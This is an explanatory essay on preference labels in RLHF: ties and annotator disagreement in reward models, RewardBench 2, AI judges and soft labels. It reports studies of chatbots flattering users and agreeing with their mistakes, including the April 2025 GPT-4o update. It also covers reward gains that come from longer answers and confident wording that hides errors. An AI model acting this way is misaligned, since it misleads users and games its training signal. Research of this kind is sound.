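An ideal reward model would score two answers far apart when people agree on which is better, and close together when people think the answers are equal or are evenly split between them. Under Bradley-Terry, ties and even splits should both give each answer a probability near 50% of being preferred.

To see whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained them from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained some with the Bradley-Terry loss and, for HelpSteer2, others by regression, in which the model learns to predict an answer's rating from 1 to 5. They trained each kind once on the majority's verdicts and once on every individual verdict. They also tested two larger models, Skywork's 27B reward model and NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B, on MultiPref.

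For Bradley-Terry models and Skywork, the table gives the average probability that people will prefer the answer with the higher score. For Nemotron and the regression models, it gives the average gap between the two scores, which is on a different scale in each model. The last column shows how well a small gap identified strongly divided pairs. It is roughly the chance that a strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement, so 50% is no better than guessing.

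| Reward model | Test data | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most called a tie | Detection of divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 46% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 44% |
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 49% |
| Nemotron 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 40% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 48% |
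| Bradley-Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Regression, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 49% |
| Regression, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 48% |

Every model gave smaller gaps to ties than to pairs with an agreed winner, so the reward models had learned something about which answers people consider equal, but almost nothing about which answers divide people. A small gap does not identify strongly divided pairs better than guessing in any row, and for Nemotron these pairs tended to have larger gaps than the others.

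The average gaps look slightly better than the last column. The regression model trained on HelpSteer2's majority labels gave divided pairs an average gap of 1.22, about halfway between its figures for ties and agreed winners. For strongly divided pairs the average was 1.34. For this model, it would be fairer to call the gaps for divided pairs somewhat smaller than those for agreed ones, rather than akin to them, as Zhang and colleagues do. The gaps were still far larger than for ties, and they varied too much to be used to identify the divided pairs.

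The figures for ties can't fall below 0.5 for a probability or zero for a gap, because they always follow whichever answer the reward model scored higher. Even a reward model that gave equal answers slightly different scores at random would average more than 0.5. The 0.58 for the model trained on all MultiPref labels may therefore reflect little more than small random differences. Skywork's 0.76 is harder to explain that way. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, Skywork predicted on average that about three in four people would prefer the answer it scored higher.

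Training on majority labels instead of all labels raised the MultiPref model's confidence from 0.67 to 0.79 on agreed pairs and from 0.58 to 0.66 on ties, as expected when voting removes minority choices from the data. Accuracy in predicting individual annotators' choices was almost the same, at 66% with majority labels and 65% with all labels. On HelpSteer2, confidence rose less and accuracy again barely changed.

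But even a model trained on all the labels, including the minority's, couldn't predict which new pairs would divide people. One possible reason is that the features that divide annotators, such as length, also have a large effect on the scores. If 60% of people prefer more detail and 40% prefer less, a reward model with one score per answer will learn to score detailed answers higher, with the largest gaps between answers that differ most in detail.

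Language models acting as judges had a similar difficulty. They picked a winner about as often on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and these were better at identifying the pairs that divided annotators.

These results show that a reward model can score one response clearly higher than another even when annotators disagreed about the pair and weren't forced to choose. They don't measure the effect of forcing a choice, because annotators in both datasets could express indifference.

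### A test with several right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 test cases for reward models. Its Ties section, with 102 cases, tests whether the models prefer some correct answers over others that are equally correct. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The researchers wrote the prompts with some help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

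To get full marks, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. The final mark is a weighted combination of these two criteria.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "violet" 2, the other rainbow colours something in between, and "brown" 1. All the correct answers score higher than the wrong one. But a chatbot trained on these scores would gain three points by changing "violet" to "red" and only one by changing "brown" to "violet", so it would be rewarded more for settling on a single colour than for avoiding a mistake. Malik and colleagues included the second requirement so that the reward for being correct outweighs any pressure to give less varied answers.

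The 21 leading models in their results scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. The highest score came from the Llama 3.1 70B version of LMUnit, a language model that rates answers as a judge. The lowest came from another judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the six judges averaged about 82, slightly above the other 15 models' average of 79. Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Llama model led the benchmark overall but came tenth on Ties, with 81.2. A reward model can therefore be very good at finding the best answer but less good at recognising that several answers are correct.

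It is hard to tell from these scores how often a reward model's preferences are arbitrary. A model can lose marks for the ordinary mistake of scoring a wrong answer above a correct one, and the combined mark doesn't separate this from favouring one correct answer over another. The questions are also much easier than the ones that divide annotators. A reward model that treats "red" and "green" alike may still strongly prefer one of the two necklace answers.

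The scores don't isolate the effect of forced choices either. If annotators chose between "red" and "green" by flipping coins, a reward model with enough data would score the two answers equally. It would learn to prefer "red" if annotators systematically favoured it, perhaps because it is the first colour that comes to mind. But a reward model can also learn such a preference from the text it was trained on before any preference labels. Size seems to matter too. Skywork-Reward-V2's 3B Llama model scored 67.7, while the 8B version scored 81.2. If both were trained on the same labels, as one would expect of models from the same family, the labels can't explain the difference.

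Researchers still used the benchmark in 2026, though not always with the Ties section. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which describes a method for improving AI judges, leaves it out because it doesn't fit the evaluation format. Each Ties prompt has several good answers, while prompts in the other sections have one good answer and three bad ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes ties among its six categories. A developer who compares reward models on only the other five won't see whether the model with the highest average strongly prefers one correct answer to another.

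## Which behaviours of trained models can be traced to forced choices?

A reward model's preferences affect users only if the chatbot learns them during training. Researchers have linked preference labels to five behaviours of trained chatbots: long and heavily formatted answers, a confident tone, agreement with the user, repetitive output, and one-sided or evasive replies to contested questions. Each behaviour could come from how annotators break ties, or from annotators really preferring such answers.

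Nobody appears to have separated these explanations by training one chatbot on labels collected with a tie option and another on labels collected without one. A rougher check is to compare existing chatbots by how their labels were collected. If a habit is just as strong when annotators could call a tie, or when nobody compared answers at all, forced choice is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Longer and more formatted answers

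If annotators break ties by choosing the longer answer, the reward model scores longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot write more. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's effect comes from length in *A Long Way to Go*. They started with Llama-7B, a small open model already trained on example answers, and trained it further on three preference datasets.

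Of the three datasets, only WebGPT has labels from annotators. The second comes from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one. The table shows how often the longer answer was preferred and how training changed the chatbot. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes.

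| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Annotators with a tie option | 55.7% | 100, then 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 203, then 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 63.1% | 59, then 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. Few of the new WebGPT answers were as short as the old ones, which weakens this comparison. With a stronger penalty keeping the chatbot close to its starting point, 15% of the gain remained among answers of similar length.

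They also tried training without a reward model, rewarding the chatbot only for getting close to a target length. On WebGPT questions, simulated annotators (language models from OpenAI) preferred the result to the original chatbot 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The simulated annotators may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave even longer WebGPT answers, which won only 48% of the time.

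Annotators for WebGPT chose longer answers only slightly more often than shorter ones, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins. On most other pairs, the models' scores for the two answers stayed close together.

Forced ties could produce a slight imbalance of this kind. Suppose a fifth of pairs are ties, annotators pick the longer answer in 80% of those, and length makes no difference elsewhere. Longer answers would then win 56% of the time overall. But WebGPT's annotators could choose "Equally good", so they didn't have to break ties. Upvoters on Stack Exchange didn't have to compare answers, and RLCD had no annotators. The longer answer won more often in the Stack Exchange and RLCD datasets than in WebGPT,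 and the chatbot's answers got longer with all three.

The best evidence that labels caused answers to grow longer comes from the Stack Exchange data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, then trained again. The new chatbot's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. Balancing the data worked less well on RLCD, where answers shrank only from 94 to 82 tokens and lost more often than they won. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right 52.6% of the time, little better than guessing.

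The researchers didn't measure headings, bullet points or bold type, though these could spread in the same way. Annotators in Zhang and colleagues' data often disagreed about format even though they could express indifference, so many people probably have real views about layout. The length results come from small models from 2023, and developers of current chatbots may handle length very differently.

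### A confident tone

Annotators who can't check an answer, such as the one recommending the Sieve of Eratosthenes, may judge it by how confident it sounds. A chatbot trained on many such choices would learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues counted strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the answers of models at several stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. The researchers also gave multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, mostly with a request to show how certain they were. About 20% of the answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Only 53% of the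 answers with a strengthener were correct.

To see where the habit came from, Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, with replies that either stated the answer plainly or opened with an expression of certainty or uncertainty. The plain replies scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the plain and uncertain replies implies that annotators would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

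The preference data used to train that reward model is much less biased. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so annotators seem to dislike hedging but not to favour emphatic certainty.

A plain statement can still mislead people. In another experiment, participants saw the start of an answer to a hard question about a capital city and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with strengtheners, so a chatbot that just stops hedging will sound confident to most users.

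Annotators may also have had a good reason to reject hedged answers. In the multiple-choice test, only 32% of the answers with a weakener were correct. If hedged answers are also more often wrong in preference data, some annotators rejected them because they were wrong. The label counts don't adjust for this. They also pool data from annotators who could express indifference (WebGPT and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries) with data from Anthropic's annotators, who couldn't, and with a synthetic dataset. Separate counts for each dataset would at least show whether hedged answers lose more often when people have to choose.

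In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5. Answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Other crowdworkers looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers were more likely to miss errors in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

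These crowdworkers rated each answer on a scale and could give two answers the same score, so forced choice can't explain their trust in assertive answers. Adding a tie option wouldn't correct this trust either, because an annotator misled by an assertive tone has no reason to choose a tie.

Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes chatbots more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Llama 2's annotators had no tie option, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores.

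All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants could rank answers as tied, and their rankings agreed closely with the Model Spec on honesty about uncertainty. People may therefore object less to hedging when they think about what makes a good answer than when they pick one quickly.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the user's claim or work doesn't deserve. An annotator may reward it because the user's opinion seems right, or because contradicting the user seems rude.

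Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They often apologised when a user questioned a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether the labels encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the annotator's choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Annotators also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

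Optimising for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers to each prompt from an early version of Claude and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or repeat a user's error. During its own reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' errors and to tailor its feedback to their preferences. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training probably contributed too.

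Another experiment shows that people who can't check the facts may prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake. Crowdworkers without internet access compared two replies to each of 266 misconceptions: one that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to spot. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

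More recent work suggests that annotators prefer agreement less strongly than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it, on a seven-step scale. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the human majority on about 92% of a test sample.

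The team applied this to Anthropic's data, to votes from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), and to Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries compared four replies at a time. The last column of the table leaves out the pairs in which both replies were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Equally | Preferred reply agrees less | More agreeable reply wins, if they differ |
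|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The first two rows allow only a rough comparison of forced and free choices. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick a reply, while Arena's voters could call a tie or reject both. If crowdworkers forced to break ties had often favoured the more agreeable reply, it should have won more often in Anthropic's data than in Arena's, but it won 59% of the time in both. The two projects also differ in their prompts, their models and the people judging, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the tie button.

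The results for users who are wrong fit the forced-choice explanation even less well. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points in Arena and only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the raters' roles. Arena's voters are users judging replies to their own questions, so they may enjoy being told they are right. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about diverse values.

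Current chatbots can be sycophantic for reasons that have little to do with labels. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that saying "I believe the answer is X" led seven families of models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training a model to be warm made it more sycophantic.

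The best-known case of sycophancy in a released chatbot involved voluntary feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

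OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Users rate a single reply without comparing it to another, and can ignore the buttons if they have no opinion. OpenAI thought this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also suspected that changes to ChatGPT's memory had contributed, and called its assessment early.

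OpenAI used comparisons in its checks before release, which drew on side-by-side preferences, thumbs ratings and usage patterns from a small group of users. These users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI didn't say what made up its main reward signal, so the case can't show whether labels from trained annotators had been restraining the flattery. It does show that a developer can make a chatbot more sycophantic by rewarding approval, without forcing anyone to choose between answers.

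### Less varied answers

Forcing annotators to pick between two equally good jokes does not make a chatbot's output repetitive if they pick at random. Over enough labels, random choices average out and leave the chatbot's odds of telling one joke rather than the other unchanged.

A model's answers become less varied if annotators share a preference for what is familiar. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the researchers who introduced the Verbalized Sampling method found such a preference in 2025. Annotators tended to favour answers that a base model, one with no training on preferences, gave a higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. The researchers call this typicality bias.

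A small amount of algebra shows what this does to a chatbot. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the chatbot starts out telling them with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. If annotators favour typical text, the reward model learns a gap of

$$\Delta = \alpha\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where α measures how strong the preference is. Idealised RLHF again multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where β is the penalty weight, so the new odds are

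$$\left(\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If α equals β, the odds are squared, so a chatbot that told joke A 80% of the time and joke B 20% would now tell joke A 94% of the time.

Of the five habits, this one has the most plausible link to ties. Typicality bias affects choices between equally correct answers, and annotators might mark many of those pairs as ties if they had a tie button. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or style, and readers may find familiar wording easier to follow. The finding can't show how many annotators would have called a tie.

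Other work suggests that preference training reduces variety, but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu (not the one on ties) that followed models through training. Learning from example answers preserved variety, but direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. Some of this may be an improvement, because TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions and most users want a chatbot to give the same correct answer every time.

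A lack of variety can also come from the training examples. The same paper on character names describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Post-training data is the material used to turn a base model into a chatbot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that training on examples can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Some models produce answers more varied than the human ones they are meant to imitate.

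Newer models still tend to repeat one answer when they should vary their answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts that should have produced each of several options equally often. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, but that training can include example answers as well as preference pairs.

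The models could describe the right spread even though they didn't produce it. Verbalized Sampling uses this ability. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Preference training therefore seems to leave the model able to give some of the alternatives but unlikely to offer them unprompted.

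### One-sided and evasive replies

Preference labels can push a chatbot towards one side of a contested question or towards the middle, depending on the annotators' views. In the earlier euthanasia example, the one-sided answer won because most of the 100 annotators agreed with it. Suppose instead that 45 support legalisation, 45 oppose it and 10 prefer a balanced answer. If both camps prefer a balanced answer to the other side's, it beats each one-sided answer by 55 to 45. A reply that avoids the question could win in the same way.

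These annotators all have a preference, so a tie button would change nothing. Forced choice would matter more between two equally balanced replies, where annotators may fall back on personal opinion. No study of trained chatbots appears to have tested for this effect.

Even measuring a chatbot's political leaning is difficult, partly because researchers often force the chatbot itself to choose. Many have used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that most earlier studies using the test made models pick one of its options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose, and different answers again when they could reply in free text. Their answers also changed with the wording of the statements and the method used to force a choice.

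Some researchers still defend the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for millions of responses, which would be impractical with open-ended answers, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This is a fair reason to use the test for large-scale comparisons of models. But agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that a chatbot would express the same opinion unprompted in conversation, so the scores are weak evidence about what its annotators taught it.

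Developers have since built tests closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines political bias and describes an automated way to measure it. According to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide, OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 had 30% less bias than earlier models. MediaPost reports that the bias usually took the form of a personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that amplified the user's slant, and that political refusals were rare.

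Anthropic published its own test of political bias in November 2025. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes the test, which uses pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite political sides and measures whether the chatbot engages equally well with both, acknowledges opposing views and refuses to answer. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives the company's scores for even-handedness: 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

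Both companies were testing their own products, and Anthropic used Claude as the grader. As a check, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts evasive replies as biased.

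Ordinary users may also judge chatbots more harshly than developers do. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers that more users trusted. A user may see bias in any answer that contradicts them, so perceived slant can differ from measured slant. But if a small change to the prompt can remove much of the slant, it is not a fixed result of the labels.

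Developers also shape political replies directly. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewards Claude for showing written character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Claude's even-handedness may therefore come from these traits, its system prompt, human labels or all three, and the test scores can't show which.

### Which links are best supported?

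The evidence linking labels to behaviour is strongest and most direct for answer length, because Singhal and colleagues changed the preference data and got a chatbot that wrote shorter answers. The evidence is weaker for loss of variety, which appeared at the preference-training stage but could be caused by the training method as well as the labels. It is weakest for agreement with users. This behaviour has been studied the most, but optimising for human preferences reduced some forms of sycophancy and increased others.

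Confident tone comes fourth because the main evidence for it is a comparison of three GPT-3 models that may differ in more than RLHF, and the bias in the labels is small. One-sided and evasive replies come last because the tests measure a finished chatbot's behaviour and can't show which part of its training caused it.

This order applies to preference labels in general. The evidence on forced choice in particular is much weaker, and some of it counts against a link. Length bias appeared without forced labels, and people preferred agreement equally often when Anthropic forced a choice and when Arena did not. Less varied output remains the best candidate for an effect of forced choice, because a shared preference for familiar answers could decide the pairs that annotators would otherwise call ties.

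## What changes when a language model does the choosing?

Many developers now use an AI judge, a language model that compares or rates answers, in place of some or all of their annotators. A judge is cheaper than a person and can work through hundreds of thousands of pairs. Developers usually ask it which of two answers is better, as they ask annotators, and often require it to pick one. But a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, so a developer can see how close the judge came to picking the other answer, which an annotator's click on A or B doesn't show.

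### From a written principle to a soft label

Anthropic used these probabilities in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early project that trained a chatbot on AI preference labels. The researchers wanted to make the chatbot harmless without human labels about harm, though they still used human labels for helpfulness.

In the first stage, the chatbot criticised and rewrote its own replies to harmful requests, and the team trained it on the rewritten versions. In the labelling stage, the chatbot wrote two replies to each prompt, and the team drew one of 16 principles at random, such as choosing the less harmful reply. A second model then received the conversation, the principle and the two replies, laid out as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The team took the probabilities this model gave to "A" and "B", rescaled them to add up to one, and used them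 as soft labels to train the reward model.

If the judge gives A a probability of $q$, the loss for the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

which is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \ln(q/(1-q))$. A label of 55% therefore asks for a gap of 0.2 points and 95% for a gap of 2.9. With $q$ at 50%, this is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for ties. If the developer turned the 55% into a plain win for A, training on that pair would keep pushing the scores apart, exactly as it would for a 95% pair.

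Bai and colleagues got much better results when they used the judge's probabilities as soft labels than when they recorded only which option won. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options the judge gave 55% were right about 55% of the time. This makes sense when one option is right. If the question is whether it is acceptable to discipline a pet physically, a 55% probability for option A could at best estimate the share of people who would choose A, and a judge that is well calibrated about facts may still estimate that share poorly.

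### How a near-tie gets lost

The near-tie can disappear if the judge reasons before it answers. Bai and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasoning first, and its final probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%. They responded by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 points, so the limit stops the reward model from becoming overconfident. But it doesn't restore the near-ties, because a clear win and a narrow one that the reasoning has exaggerated both end up at about 60%.

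A developer could instead have the judge reason about the same pair ten times and count the verdicts, which takes ten times as much compute. Six verdicts for A would give a label of 60%, this time based on how the verdicts split across the ten runs.

A 50% label from a model judge is as ambiguous as one from annotators, since it can mean that two proofs are equally clear or that a pet question is evenly balanced. The team draws only one principle per pair, so if one principle favours A and another favours B, the label depends on which one they happened to draw and doesn't record the conflict.

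### Labels in open training recipes

Later open recipes often leave out soft labels. The Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3* in November 2024, and other developers reused its preference data in 2025. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

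Two answers with the same average therefore never form a pair, which has the same effect as dropping ties, as InstructGPT did. But the averages move in steps of a quarter of a point, so one extra point for honesty is enough to produce a winner. That pair counts as much as one whose answers are three points apart.

Hugging Face used the Tülu 3 pairs for its small model SmolLM3 (2025), and made other pairs for the model's reasoning mode without any judge. For these, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote every chosen answer, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. The Allen Institute took the same approach with its reasoning model Olmo 3 later that year. The larger model probably writes the better answer most of the time. But if both models correctly name a colour of the rainbow, the larger model's answer is still labelled as chosen, because the two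 answers are never compared and a tie can't be recorded.

### Answer order and the tie option

A language model acting as a judge can change its verdict when the same two answers swap places. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of similar answers that one model had written to the same question, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the questions. An early version of Claude did so on 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first.

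These judges are more than three years old. Order should matter most when two answers are very similar, but people are likely to call such pairs ties. A judge that is shown each pair once would turn many of those ties into wins for the first answer, which has the same effect as a coin flip if the order is random.

Soft labels are also subject to position bias. Suppose that, for a given pair of answers, a judge gives 80% to whichever comes first. Training on a single label would push the reward model to score the first answer 1.4 points above the second. If the developer runs the judge in both orders and averages the results, the label is 50%.

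Zheng and colleagues used the swap differently, counting a win only if an answer won in both orders and recording a tie otherwise. A developer can therefore get ties even from a judge that always names a winner, but such a tie shows only that the judge's preference between the answers was weaker than its bias towards one position.

Their judges could also declare a tie, and how ties were counted greatly affected how reliable the judges looked. Leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other (81%). Figures like these helped make AI judges popular. With those cases included, GPT-4's agreement with people was 66%, compared with 63% between people. Neither GPT-4 nor another person was very good at predicting when someone would see a difference.

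Language models may also choose the tie option too rarely, which could be why the two that Liu and colleagues used found far fewer ties in Anthropic's data than Dsouza and Kovatchev's students did. The two studies worded the question differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Pairs that divide people

A language model judge that nearly always picks a winner can be unfair to a chatbot when people disagree about what it should do. Zhang and colleagues found that judges picked a winner about as often when annotators were divided over a pair of answers as when they agreed. They explain that this affects evaluation because some developers adopt one consistent policy for divisive prompts, such as refusing if any users think the chatbot should, or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Annotators split over such replies, but a judge tends to favour answers with particular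 qualities, so the same policy can lose repeatedly.

Suppose one chatbot answers the necklace question by asking who the gift is for, and another recommends gold. If people are evenly split between the two, each chatbot should win half the time. A language model judge that picks the direct recommendation nine times out of ten would give the first chatbot a win rate of 10%. Its developer might conclude that asking questions makes the chatbot worse, even though half of its users prefer to be asked.

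Zhang and colleagues found examples of this in WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge grades chatbots' replies to users' requests. They built a method for spotting prompts that are likely to divide people, and used it to find cases where the judge marked chatbots down for refusing an unsafe request or for asking the user to clarify an underspecified one.

Whether the penalty for asking questions is unfair depends on how users' preferences split. If 80% of users want a recommendation, a judge that picks it matches what most of them want, though its verdict doesn't show that the other 20% disagree. If users are evenly split, a tie would reflect their preferences best. Picking a side at random would then do less harm than always picking the same one, because each chatbot would win about half the time. The bias could also affect training, since a developer who used this judge to make preference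 labels would be training the chatbot to stop asking questions.

### Why not score each answer separately?

A developer could avoid asking for a winner by having the judge score each answer on its own, but the two scores are often equal. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. Each judge saw one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. The researchers checked whether the answer marked as chosen in the dataset had the higher score.

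On the five-point scale, the share of ties ranged from 42.5% to 69%, depending on the judge. The table shows four of the judges. "Same winner" means the judge agreed with GPT-4's preference.

| Judge | Scale | Same winner | Tie | Opposite winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 1–5 | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% |
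| Phi-4 14B | 1–10 | 42.7% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| Prometheus v2 7B | 1–5 | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% |
| Prometheus v2 7B | 1–10 | 34.6% | 30.7% | 34.7% |

Ties are common because judges tend to give high scores. On the ten-point scale, some gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Most answers look good when judged alone, and Girrbach and colleagues note that showing both answers together can reduce the problem. This helps explain why pairwise choice appeals to developers who need a winner for every pair.

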